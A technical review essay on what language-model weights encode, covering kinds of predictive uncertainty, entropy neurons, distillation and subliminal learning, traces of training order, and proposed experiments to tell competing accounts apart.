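*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the two-way split is too crude for language models and calls for classification by source. At least five causes are worth distinguishing, and changing the model or the context should affect each one differently.

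| Cause | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in the source | A coin toss | Larger models are just as uncertain, and seeing one outcome doesn't change the prediction |
| Missing fact | An obscure birth date | A larger model is confident, or stating the answer earlier in the context removes the surprise |
| Pattern beyond the model's computation | The moves of a chess game, given only the final position | More examples barely help, but a larger model or intermediate steps do |
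| Unfamiliar text | A language that was rare in training | Surprisal is high throughout and falls as the passage goes on |
| Confident error | A common phrase with an unexpected ending | Surprisal is much higher than the entropy of the prediction |

The last sign can be checked with only the model's probabilities and the correct token. If a model gives 0.99 to one token and 0.01 to another, its entropy is about 0.08 bits. If the second token comes next, the surprisal is 6.6 bits. One such case could be chance, since a 1% event should happen now and then. If surprisal exceeds entropy on average across many similar contexts, the model is overconfident there.

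High perplexity on unfamiliar text usually has several causes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English and then given text in a language with little available data. More multilingual data would reduce the model's uncertainty. But the model may lack the vocabulary, the grammar and the facts, and even a good translation of the passage would contain some randomness.

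A model may be certain of an answer but uncertain how to word it, for example whether to begin with "Paris", "It" or "The". The survey of trustworthy deep learning describes a method by Kuhn and colleagues (2023) that samples several answers, groups those that imply one another, and computes the entropy over the groups. If all the samples are phrasings of one answer, the entropy is zero.

### Telling the knowable from the unknowable

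*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) bases an experiment on the first sign in the table, agreement with a larger model. It uses the example of Vänern, a Swedish lake. Many continuations are reasonable after "Vänern is", but only one is likely after "Vänern is the largest lake in", so a model that spreads its probability over several continuations there is missing a fact.

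The experiment used the LLaMA model with 7 billion weights as the small model and a version with 30 or 65 billion as the large model, which stood in for the truth. It covered tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. The small model's uncertainty was labelled reducible if the large model had an entropy close to zero, and irreducible if its entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits. The text came from Wikipedia articles written after the models were trained, so the large model could not have memorised it.

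Linear probes of the small model's activations predicted these labels with a score of 0.93 to 0.94, where guessing scores 0.5. The small model's entropy alone scored 0.54. Without further training, the same probes scored about 0.8 on computer code. The task was easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers had left out tokens on which the large model was moderately uncertain. When those tokens were included, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

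A model's output probabilities for a coin flip and an unknown fact can be identical, but its activations often differ. The weights evidently help distinguish the kinds of question that have a single answer, even when they don't supply that answer. The labels are only approximate, because uncertainty about a fact that both models lack would be labelled irreducible.

The second method doesn't need a larger model. Ahdritz and colleagues took a prompt, added one of the model's own guesses as a hint, and then repeated the prompt as if it began a new document. A model that is missing a fact should tend to copy the hint, but one example should make little difference when many continuations are possible.

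They first tried this on a small transformer trained with artificial questions. Some questions had a fixed answer of 0 or 1, like the unknown fact, and others got a new random answer every time, like the coin. When the transformer gave both answers about equal probability, a hint changed its prediction for a fixed-answer question, even if the hint was wrong, but not for a random one. However, the first digit of every question showed which type it was, and ordinary language has no such label.

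The hint test scored between 0.61 and 0.71 with LLaMA, compared with at most 0.56 for entropy alone. With the Pythia models, the hint test scored 0.53 to 0.54, no better than entropy. A model's response to a hint is therefore an unreliable sign of what it knows.

Later methods estimate reducible uncertainty without a larger model. Bakman and colleagues replace the unknown P* with the same model given an ideal prompt. They approximate the difference with three features of the activations that indicate whether the model relies on the supplied text, understands it, and answers honestly. On questions about a supplied text, this improved detection of wrong answers by up to 13 points on their measure. The ideal prompt must work for all questions on average, so it can't supply every fact that the weights lack. The method is therefore better suited to errors from misreading a passage than to errors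 from missing knowledge.

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, measure how strongly a token's probability would respond to small changes in all the weights:

reducible uncertainty ≈ ‖∇p‖²

Here ∇p lists how much the probability p changes with each weight. The researchers combined this gradient measure with entropy and a third measure, tracked all three while models worked through problems, and used the resulting curves to predict wrong final answers. The best prediction score was 0.807, for a small Qwen model on school mathematics, but the score for the same model on logic puzzles was 0.519. On mathematics, entropy alone did about as well as all three measures together, and the gradient measure alone did slightly worse.

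This improves error detection, but it doesn't establish that the gradient distinguishes the coin from the fact. The formula treats all weights as equally uncertain, although the weights used to predict a coin toss should be less uncertain after training on a million tosses. For a choice between two answers, ∇p also contains the factor p(1 − p), which is ¼ for both the coin and the fact. The gradient can distinguish them only if the rest of the network responds differently to the two contexts.

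### Average entropy equals average loss

A pretrained model's probabilities contain an accurate estimate of its total loss. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, show that after training, the average entropy of a model's predictions equals its average cross-entropy on the training data. They found no earlier report of this for language models, although the proof is short.

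The earlier formula for the loss was −z_c + log Σ_k exp(z_k), where z_k is the score of token k and c is the token that came next. The entropy differs only in its first term:

entropy = −Σ_k p_k z_k + log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here p_k is the predicted probability of token k. Multiplying every score z_k by a number slightly above 1 makes all predictions a little more confident and changes the loss at a rate of Σ_k p_k z_k − z_c. If training has reached a minimum, no small change to the output weights can lower the average loss, so this rate must average zero. Σ_k p_k z_k and z_c are then equal on average, and so are the loss and the entropy.

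Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, but Zucchet and Linderman found that the equality held closely in the OLMo 2 and Pythia models on the data each model had last trained on. After instruction tuning, it held on the tuning data but no longer on the pretraining data, so a fine-tuned model's entropy is a less reliable guide to how well it predicts ordinary text.

Combined with the formula for expected loss, the result means that

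average entropy of the model = average entropy of the source + average divergence

A pretrained model is therefore more uncertain than its source by exactly its reducible loss. In this sense, its weights record how badly it predicts. They record only its total uncertainty, without separating randomness in the source from facts the model doesn't know. The weights don't need to store a history of errors, because the match between the model's uncertainty and its loss follows from the condition that holds at the minimum of the loss.

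Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models tend to fail more by giving some probability to tokens that wouldn't occur than by being too sure of the likely ones. This is true on average, but a model can still be overconfident in some contexts if it is underconfident in others.

In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) recorded whether the correct token was the model's first choice, second choice and so on for each prediction. They then took the typical probability that correct tokens received at each rank and scaled these values to add up to 1. Late in training, the scaled values almost exactly matched how often the correct token had each rank. They take this as evidence that a model assigns probabilities according to its own chance of error instead of approximating the true distribution of language. This contrast seems too strong, because a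 model that approximates the true distribution imperfectly, and whose probabilities account for its errors, would show the same match.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Multiplying all the scores by the same number changes the model's confidence in every context. Some neurons have a similar effect in individual contexts. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines "entropy neurons", which have large output weights but hardly affect any token's score directly.

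Entropy neurons work through layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size before the model computes a score for each token. An entropy neuron adds to the activations in a direction that the output weights map to almost zero. Suppose the part of the activations that affects the scores has length 3, and the neuron adds 4 at right angles to it. The total length is now 5, so after rescaling, that part is only 60% as large as it would have been, and so are the scores. If the model is choosing between just two tokens whose scores would have differed by 2, the probability of the more likely token falls from 0.88 to 0.77, but it is still ranked first.

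Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, which the model predicted confidently. When they prevented one entropy neuron from rising above its usual level, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to another 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong, which the researchers call hedging.

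They also found neurons that move predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, predictions with higher entropy were closer to those frequencies. When the context gives little information about the next token, a model relies on how common each token is, which it also learned from the data.

Connecting uncertainty with particular weights requires experiments like these, in which researchers alter neurons and measure the effect. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The neurons adjust the spread of predictions on many subjects, so they are not where the model stores the subjects it predicts badly.

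Entropy neurons also explain only part of a model's confidence. Instruction tuning and similar training often change how confident a model is, yet *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same ones, with very similar properties, before and after.

### Surprise at the right words

A model can assign higher perplexity to a wrong sentence than to a right one without assigning a low probability to the word that makes it wrong. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, using pairs of prompts that differed in only one or a few "pivotal" words. One pair contrasted "the person with a green chair", which is ambiguous after "Andrei approached", with "the person who had a green chair". They measured how much of the change in perplexity came from the pivotal words in four open models with 3 to 7 billion weights.

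Pivotal words contributed more than other words but on average never accounted for the whole change. In the tests of pronoun agreement and of which nouns can perform an action, they accounted for at most half. Models could also choose the right sentence very often without showing the expected pattern, so accuracy was a poor indicator of which words they had given low probability.

Prins and colleagues infer that the models rely on cues other than the expected linguistic ones. Part of the result may have a more ordinary explanation. If "the boy hurt himself" becomes "the boy hurt herself", a good reader will be surprised at "herself" and may also expect "her" instead of "his" later in the sentence. The pivotal word then causes a change in surprisal that the calculation assigns to a later word. This explains the share that fell on full stops less convincingly.

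### A token as target and as context

A model learns to predict each token in a training text, and then uses that token to predict what follows. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) separated these two roles in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* by corrupting about 10% of the tokens in a training text. In one version, they replaced each chosen token with a random one. In another, they replaced it with a wrong token to which a language model assigned a high probability given the preceding words.

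A model trained on clean text had an average loss of 17.4 on the random replacements, 6.6 on the predictable ones and 4.0 on the original tokens. Despite this difference, the two kinds of corruption raised loss on clean text by similar amounts when GPT-2 models were trained on the corrupted texts.

They then used the wrong tokens only as targets or only as context. When the wrong tokens were only targets, the model had to predict them but was given the original tokens when predicting later words. Random tokens did more harm here, as their higher loss would suggest. When the wrong tokens were only context, the model never had to predict them but had to use them to predict the rest of the text, and the predictable tokens did more harm. In later tests with other models, random tokens were worse by 0.06 to 0.09 as targets and predictable tokens were worse by 0.04 to 0.07 as context, so the two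 effects largely cancelled out.

A further test varied how well the replacement tokens fitted the words before and after them. Replacements that fitted the preceding words better always did less harm as prediction targets. They did less harm as context only if they also fitted the words that followed, and otherwise did more. A plausible wrong token probably leads the model to expect the wrong continuation, whereas a random token is easy to recognise as noise.

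Text written by a language model can have the same problem. Yuan and colleagues replaced stretches of 32 tokens in human text with a model's own continuation and then returned to the original. When the model always chose its most likely token, the inserted text had an average loss of 1.2, but the loss on the first human token after it rose by 9.6. Random tokens had a higher loss, 13.6, but raised the loss on the next human token by less, 6.4.

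A token's surprisal measures only how hard it is to predict, not how much the model learns from it or whether what it learns is useful. Removing the loss on the predictable wrong tokens, even with their positions known exactly, repaired none of the damage. Marking them as unreliable in the input repaired about 40%, because the model could then use the marks when predicting later tokens.

### Three readings of high perplexity

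A model with high perplexity on a text has usually still stored some information that helps predict it. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and a model that had stored nothing would give them equal probability, for a surprisal of 15.6 bits per token. Even a perplexity of 200 corresponds to an average surprisal of 7.6 bits per token, which is 8 bits lower.

A narrower and more plausible claim is that the model may predict that a birth date comes next but not which one. Even then, high perplexity is weak evidence that the date is missing from the weights, because Deeb and Roger found that retraining can bring back apparently forgotten dates.

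High perplexity can also mean that the model has correctly stored a broad distribution. To predict a fair coin well, it has to learn that heads and tails are equally likely and that other tokens almost never follow. Similarly, a wide spread of probability after "Vänern is" is a sign that the model has learned how articles begin. Ahdritz and colleagues found that the entropies of small and large models were strongly correlated. This suggests that much of the uncertainty about ordinary text reflects real variation in what comes next, although large and small models may also lack some of the same facts.

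The third possibility is that the weights hold conflicting content. Suppose half of the training texts date an event to 1948 and half to 1949, with nothing to show which date a new text will give. The best prediction gives each date a probability of one half. By the formula, this uncertainty is irreducible even though the event happened in only one year, because P* describes the texts and not the world. The output looks the same as it would for a coin toss. But if one kind of source usually gives 1948 and the model has learned this, naming the source in the prompt should make the model much more certain.

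There is little direct evidence for this third reading. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied a different conflict, in which the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, a prompt might state that Kentucky's official language is Japanese and then begin the same sentence again for the model to complete. They disabled 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model, and some answers changed from "English" to "Japanese".

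The effect was small, though larger than for random neurons. Of the answers that had followed the model's training, 0.4% switched to the prompt's version, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Of the answers that had followed neither, 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. The neurons may have some influence on which source the model follows, but the experiment doesn't show whether the weights store two conflicting facts together.

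When perplexity is high on ordinary prose, the best first guess is a broad distribution, because many next words are acceptable. On a question with one answer, a missing or hard-to-reach fact is more likely. Conflicting content is worth testing for when the model concentrates its probability on a few specific answers that exclude one another.

### Why low perplexity is ambiguous too

A model may predict a text well because it memorised it, because it learned a general rule, or because the text would be easy for almost any model. It may also use information from the prompt. In the experiment on entropy neurons, GPT-2's loss fell sharply on the second copy of each 100-token passage, although its weights had not changed.

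Averaging can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose a model has to copy 999 zeros followed by a single 1. If it predicts the zeros almost perfectly but gives the final 1 a surprisal of 10 bits, the copy is wrong even though the average is 0.01 bits per token and the perplexity is about 1.007.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that such cases are unavoidable for a broad class of transformers. If a model can copy every beginning of some infinite string of bits with near-certainty, it must copy some other long strings wrongly even as their average surprisal approaches zero. This happens because these transformers produce almost identical outputs for two long inputs that differ in very few places. They saw the same trend in a small transformer trained to copy and, with more noise, in the language model Gemma 3 4B. The theorem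 concerns very long inputs, so it doesn't mean that low perplexity on a short sentence usually hides an error.

Even for a single prediction, perplexity combines accuracy with confidence. If a model chooses between two answers, is right with frequency a and always gives its choice a probability q, its average loss is

−a log₂ q − (1 − a) log₂(1 − q)

A model that is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% confident has an average loss of about 1.00 bits. One that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has an average loss of 0.72 bits. The less accurate model has lower perplexity because its confidence matches its accuracy.

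False text can also be easy to predict. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with a private form that limits how much a model can learn from any one example. The privately trained models often wrote text with lower perplexity, but the ordinary models' text was more factually accurate on average. In the generated texts on scientific topics, perplexity did not predict how many of the claims were true.

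## Experiments that would tell the accounts apart

Perplexity alone can't distinguish between several accounts of what the weights store, so a useful experiment has to hold a network's predictions or its data fixed and change something else. The accounts also have to be stated strictly, because the claim that weights encode a predictor, perhaps among other things, rules nothing out. The table lists the results expected under each account, assuming that the kind of content it describes is the only kind that matters.

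| Experiment | Predictor | Stored data | Past errors | Learned structure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Match the outputs of networks trained on different data | They fine-tune alike | The weights still reveal the data | Different corrections leave different weights | A network quickly regains skills it once had | Run in part |
| 2. Compare training frequencies with a source that treats all entities alike | Training frequencies win, because they give the lowest loss | Only questions close to the training examples get right answers | Random variation in the targets affects the result | New combinations of known facts get right answers | Run on synthetic text |
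| 3. Train on the same data in a different order | Order stops mattering once outputs match | The same examples are stored | The final weights reveal the order | The same procedures form | Related tests run, full version proposed |
| 4. Help the model in high-perplexity contexts, then remove weights | No prediction about which help works | Supplying the fact helps, and removal affects single passages | Removal matters most where past errors were large and consistent | More computation helps, and removal affects whole kinds of context | Parts run, combination proposed |

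### Same predictions, different data

Lee, Foote and colleagues came close to running the first experiment (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025). They trained one language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the first model to match the oracle's output probabilities in both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. A third model, starting from random weights, also learned to match the oracle.

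All three models then trained on Korean for 500 steps. The model that had previously learned Korean relearned it much faster than the other two learned it, and those two learned at similar speeds. Models trained on arithmetic showed the same pattern with multiplication and division.

This is good evidence against the strict predictor account, because models with almost the same outputs responded very differently to the same training. The first model matched the oracle only approximately, and the small remaining difference might have helped it. But the model that started from random weights also matched only approximately, and it had no such advantage.

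It's less clear what survived. The weights might have held pieces of Korean text, or only grammar and useful vectors for Korean characters. Retraining on Korean also teaches Korean, which makes relearning speed hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger object that relearning speed usually has no reliable baseline. The oracle provides one here, but a sharper test would also use independent facts, as theirs does. Researchers could train a model on invented birth dates, match its outputs to those of a model that never saw them, retrain it on half of the dates and test it on the rest. If it recovered the other half, particular data must have survived the matching.

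Researchers can test a network by changing its weights slightly, which avoids the problem of teaching it new content. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows that even deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps, can compute the same function but differ in their sensitivity to noise. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Small changes to the weights reveal that one network represents the skull's symmetry, while the other, trained by ordinary gradient descent, builds the two sides through separate but entangled pathways. These tests can reveal internal differences between networks, but they don't show what data the networks were trained on.

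Training one model to match another's predictions transfers few of the examples the other has memorised. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained a Pythia model with 12 billion weights on a million web texts. They then trained a "student" with 1.4 billion weights to match its probabilities on the same texts, and a baseline of the student's size in the ordinary way. The student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 examples that the large model had memorised and the baseline had not. The student still predicted new text slightly better than the baseline did.

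That fits the idea that general abilities and memorised examples are partly separable, but it isn't a clean version of the experiment, because the student saw all the texts itself, had far fewer weights than its teacher and did not fully match the teacher's predictions. The count of inherited examples also depends on the baseline, because it leaves out examples that both the teacher and a baseline had memorised. Those made up 676 of the 706 examples that the students memorised over three runs.

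### Reading the data from the weights

Another way to test the stored-data account is to try to infer a network's training data from its final weights. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, did this for fine-tuned models whose starting weights they also had. They had the fine-tuned model label a large collection of Wikipedia passages and calculated how training on each passage would change the starting weights. They then picked passages that together would move the starting weights towards the final ones.

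In a test with a model that sorts news stories into four topics, a new model trained on 1,000 passages chosen this way reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for passages chosen at random and 88% for the true training data. But the vocabulary of the chosen passages overlapped 85% with that of the real data, only slightly more than the 82% for the random passages. The method found texts that would have a similar effect on the weights, but not necessarily the texts the model had seen.

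In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of small language models trained on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, or English. Claude could do calculations on the weights but could not run the networks. In all 15 attempts, it found the attention head that continues repeated patterns, which Kundu had located separately by running the full models. When asked for the training language, it answered "English" all 15 times. Kundu reports that in an earlier study, GPT-6 Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts on similar networks. Claude's failure therefore shows at most that the language was hard to identify from the weights, not that the weights lacked this information.

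Different training sets can also fit the same weights, as Refael and colleagues proved for certain small classifiers. An experiment that tries to identify training data from weights therefore has to compare its success with that of a good guess made without the weights.

### Subliminal learning

Matching outputs has a hidden complication if the two networks began with the same weights. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can then pick up a trait from outputs that have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

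1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than before.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a network's output on numbers is the sum of two weights, and the first weight also controls its preference for cats. Training has raised the teacher's first weight by 2, so its output on numbers is 2 higher than the student's. Gradient descent closes the gap by raising both of the student's weights equally, by 1 each. The student now matches the teacher's output on numbers and has half of the teacher's added preference for cats, although nobody trained it on cats.

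In general, if δ is the teacher's small change in weights and J lists how the outputs on the training inputs depend on each weight, one small step of matching by squared error moves the student by

η × JᵀJδ

where η is the step size. The dot product of this move with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which can't be negative. To first order, the student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. This argument needs J to be the same for both networks, which in a deep network generally requires the same starting weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that transfer also fails if the inputs used for matching and those that reveal the trait depend on the weights in nearly unrelated ways.

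The argument covers only one training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training with networks that classify handwritten digits. The student network learned only from the teacher's extra outputs, which don't represent any digit. Its updates stayed weakly aligned with the trait throughout training, and this alignment helped cause the trait to transfer.

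The effect is fragile in language models. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that limits the change in each table of weights to a small number of independent patterns, called its rank. Love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and love of eagles at rank 64, while fine-tuning all the weights removed the effect. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained at rank 32 on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers within the replies also destroys the signal.

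*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning all the weights did not transfer the trait in three models. With LoRA, Adam reliably passed on the trait, but plain gradient descent did not, even though it reached a similarly low loss. Training on the same kind of data to nearly the same loss can therefore leave different content in the weights, depending on how they are updated.

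In the first experiment, networks with a shared starting point may therefore become alike in ways that the matched outputs don't reveal, so Lee and colleagues' student with random starting weights is a useful control. Subliminal learning is consistent with the predictor account, since a liking for cats is a matter of what the model predicts. It shows that outputs on one set of inputs can carry information about outputs on another, and that a student needs suitable weights to learn that information.

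### Training frequencies or a general rule

The second experiment tests whether a network learns the chance details of its training set or the process that produced it. The random-string experiments had an exact reference for this but no rule to learn. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (November 2026), Zhang and Chen built a synthetic world with both an exact reference and a rule.

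The world had two separate groups of 500 entities, with ten facts about each entity. A single fact might be "a's mother is b" or "b's birthplace is c". A two-step sentence combines these as "a's mother's birthplace is c", without naming b. The training text contained all 10,000 single facts but only 10,000 two-step sentences, all about the first group. Zhang and Chen then asked two-step questions about the second group. A network could answer these only by combining facts in a general way, because it had never seen a two-step sentence about those entities.

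They compared the exact next-token frequencies in the training text with reference probabilities, which use the facts but treat all entities alike. After "a's mother's", for example, the reference gives equal probability to all ten relations that b has. If only two of the ten follow those words in the training text, and do so equally often, memorising which two lowers the surprisal by 1.6 nats, from ln 10 to ln 2.

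The average training loss splits into three parts:

loss = H + R + Δ

H is the entropy of the training text, which is the lowest loss any predictor can reach on it. R is the divergence between the training frequencies and the reference. Δ is the model's loss minus the reference's loss. A model that predicts like the reference has Δ = 0, while one that reproduces the training frequencies has Δ = −R and a loss of H. R came to 2.03 nats per two-step sentence, so a network can lower its loss substantially by memorising.

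An ordinary transformer with eight layers never answered more than 1.2% of the second group's questions correctly. Zhang and Chen therefore designed a network that runs the same layers twice and passes the intermediate entity, b, to the second run as an ordinary token. They trained it with different targets at the positions where the next token can't be known for certain. The table gives its average accuracy on the second group over six runs.

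| Targets at the uncertain positions | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The actual next tokens, as in ordinary training | 78% | 49% |
| The training frequencies | 93% | 73% |
| The reference probabilities | 93% | 58% |
| None, with training on the answers alone | 99% | 99% |

Under ordinary training, the network learned to combine facts and then partly lost the ability. Accuracy also fell when the targets were the reference probabilities, which remove the reward for memorising the training frequencies, so memorising them may not be what caused the loss. With these targets, the decline disappeared when Zhang and Chen stopped training the network to predict the tokens before the answer in two-step sentences. They don't know how training on those tokens interferes with combining facts.

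Late in training, the network still stored the facts. It correctly answered all the single-fact questions about the second group and nearly always found the right intermediate entity, but it often failed to use that entity to reach the answer. Testing only for stored facts would have missed this change.

The choice of reference matters even in this simple world. The reference doesn't distinguish the two groups, so it predicts a two-step sentence after half of all descriptions such as "a's mother". In the training text, two-step sentences never occur for the second group. This mismatch contributes 0.35 of the 2.03 nats. If the reference took each entity's group into account, those 0.35 nats would count as a regularity of the source and not as memorisation. For natural text, researchers can only estimate R, and they would have many more such choices to make.

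The study used one sentence format and small networks, and the positive results depend on an unusual design. The study is better evidence about how the two kinds of learning can interact than about how much a large language model does of each.

### Same data, different order

In a full version of the third experiment, researchers would start several networks from identical weights, train them on the same examples in different orders, and test what the final weights reveal about each order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that some trace of the training order survives in full-sized language models.

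They measured the probability a finished model assigns to each training example and correlated it with when the example appeared in training. The correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but they were clear over enough examples. A Pythia model's probabilities correlated with its own training order. A second Pythia model was trained on nearly the same texts in a different order, and its probabilities showed almost no correlation with the first model's order. The order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after an OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens.

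A reference model also helps, because some texts are easy to predict no matter when a model trains on them. When Kuditipudi and colleagues subtracted the log-probabilities of an independently trained model, they needed about a tenth as many examples. The best reference model had trained on nearly the same data in a different order.

They also came close to the full experiment with versions of OLMo 2 that had finished training on different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens. Their test could often identify which version had written a 640-token text, though the results varied widely. This goes against the prediction that training order has no lasting effect, but it does not contradict the broader predictor account, because all the evidence comes from the models' predictions.

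Activations can contain a clearer trace. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts in sequence. The facts were about famous people, with their names replaced by random strings. Linear probes could then tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in loss or confidence did not seem to explain the result. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier sets, that set's names moved to the "most recent" end, so the trace mainly reflects how recently the model saw a name.

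They also fine-tuned the model to state which set a name came from, and it was right about 80% of the time for names left out of the fine-tuning. Because those names were left out, the fine-tuning could not have taught the model when it had first seen them.

Both studies recover the order of the data, but only because the researchers know much of it beforehand. Kuditipudi and colleagues check a known order against the model, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues fit their probes to names whose set they already know. Neither study recovers the errors the model made. The sum of corrections in a layer doesn't record the order, because, as Irie and colleagues point out, shuffling the stored pairs of inputs and error signals leaves the layer's output unchanged. The order can affect the output only by changing the errors the model makes during training.

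The effect of the error history can be tested separately by keeping the order fixed and changing the errors. Zhang and Chen did this by using the training frequencies as targets instead of the actual next tokens. The network trained on the same sentences in the same order, and its targets were the same on average, but the change removed the random variation in its error signals. Final accuracy on the second group was at least ten points higher in five of six runs. The particular errors therefore affected what the network could do after training, although nobody has shown how to recover them from its weights.

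### Helping the model, then removing weights

The fourth experiment would start with contexts where a model's loss is high. Researchers would state the relevant fact in the prompt, give the model more computation, or replace it with a larger model, and test each change on the same tokens. Each has been tried, but on different models and text.

Larger models seem to outperform smaller ones most on facts. When Ahdritz and colleagues compared two sizes of LLaMA on Wikipedia articles, the tokens that only the larger model predicted with confidence tended to be dates, names of people and technical terms. But a larger model can store more facts and also does more computation on every token, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the difference.

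Looped models separate the two better because they rerun some of their layers without adding weights. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) continued training a model and a looped version of it. After 5 billion tokens, the ordinary version would have needed 18% more text to reach the looped one's loss. This figure is an average over all text, so it doesn't show which contexts improved. *LoopCD* (2026) found that, in the looped model Huginn, tokens whose predictions changed irregularly between passes were often numbers and arithmetic operators. A decoding method that compares the passes raised the model's score by 2.5 points when applied only to the tokens with irregular changes, about 11% of the total, and by 1.4 points when applied to all the others.

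These results are consistent with extra weights mainly supplying facts and extra passes mainly helping with calculation, but only a test on the same contexts could confirm this. Supplying a fact in the prompt needs its own control, because if the loss falls, the weights may have lacked the fact or the prompt may have made a stored fact easier to reach. Researchers could compare the effect of giving the full answer with that of a hint that names the subject but not the answer. If the hint lowers the loss nearly as much, the fact was probably in the weights.

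The last step is ablation, which means switching off some of the weights and recording where the network's predictions get worse. The curvature edits are the closest existing example. If the stored-data account is right about a set of weights, removing them should worsen predictions on only a few passages, whereas removing a shared procedure should worsen predictions in every context that uses it.

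Ablation can mislead in either direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that interventions often push activations outside the range the network normally produces. This can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, so the resulting damage may be weak evidence of what the removed part did. Replacing a part's output with one the network produces on other inputs reduces this risk. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of the same size shows how much damage to expect from removing any such weights.

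Ablation can also understate a part's role if later layers make up for its loss. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs a case in which copying the activity of any one component from another run changes the answer, but removing any one component has no effect. If two parts of a network each hold the same fact, ablating them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither holds it.

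### Accounts that describe the same fact

Some disagreements would remain after all four experiments, because the competing descriptions are true of the same weights. Irie and colleagues' dual form rewrites a layer as its starting values plus its past corrections. It gives the same output as the ordinary weights for every input, so no test of the finished layer could favour one description over the other.

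Storing text and predicting it accurately coincide in a similar way, because the bits a model saves when compressing a memorised passage equal the fall in the model's surprisal at that passage. It would therefore make no sense to look for an experiment in which the model had stored the passage but not learned to predict it, unless "stored" refers to information that a prompt can't retrieve, like the number that Kerr Winter and Janssen wrote into their networks by cyclic perturbation.

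The broad predictor account is also compatible with any learned structure. An experiment on the network that adds by rotating angles can show only that the network predicts sums by rotation rather than with a lookup table.
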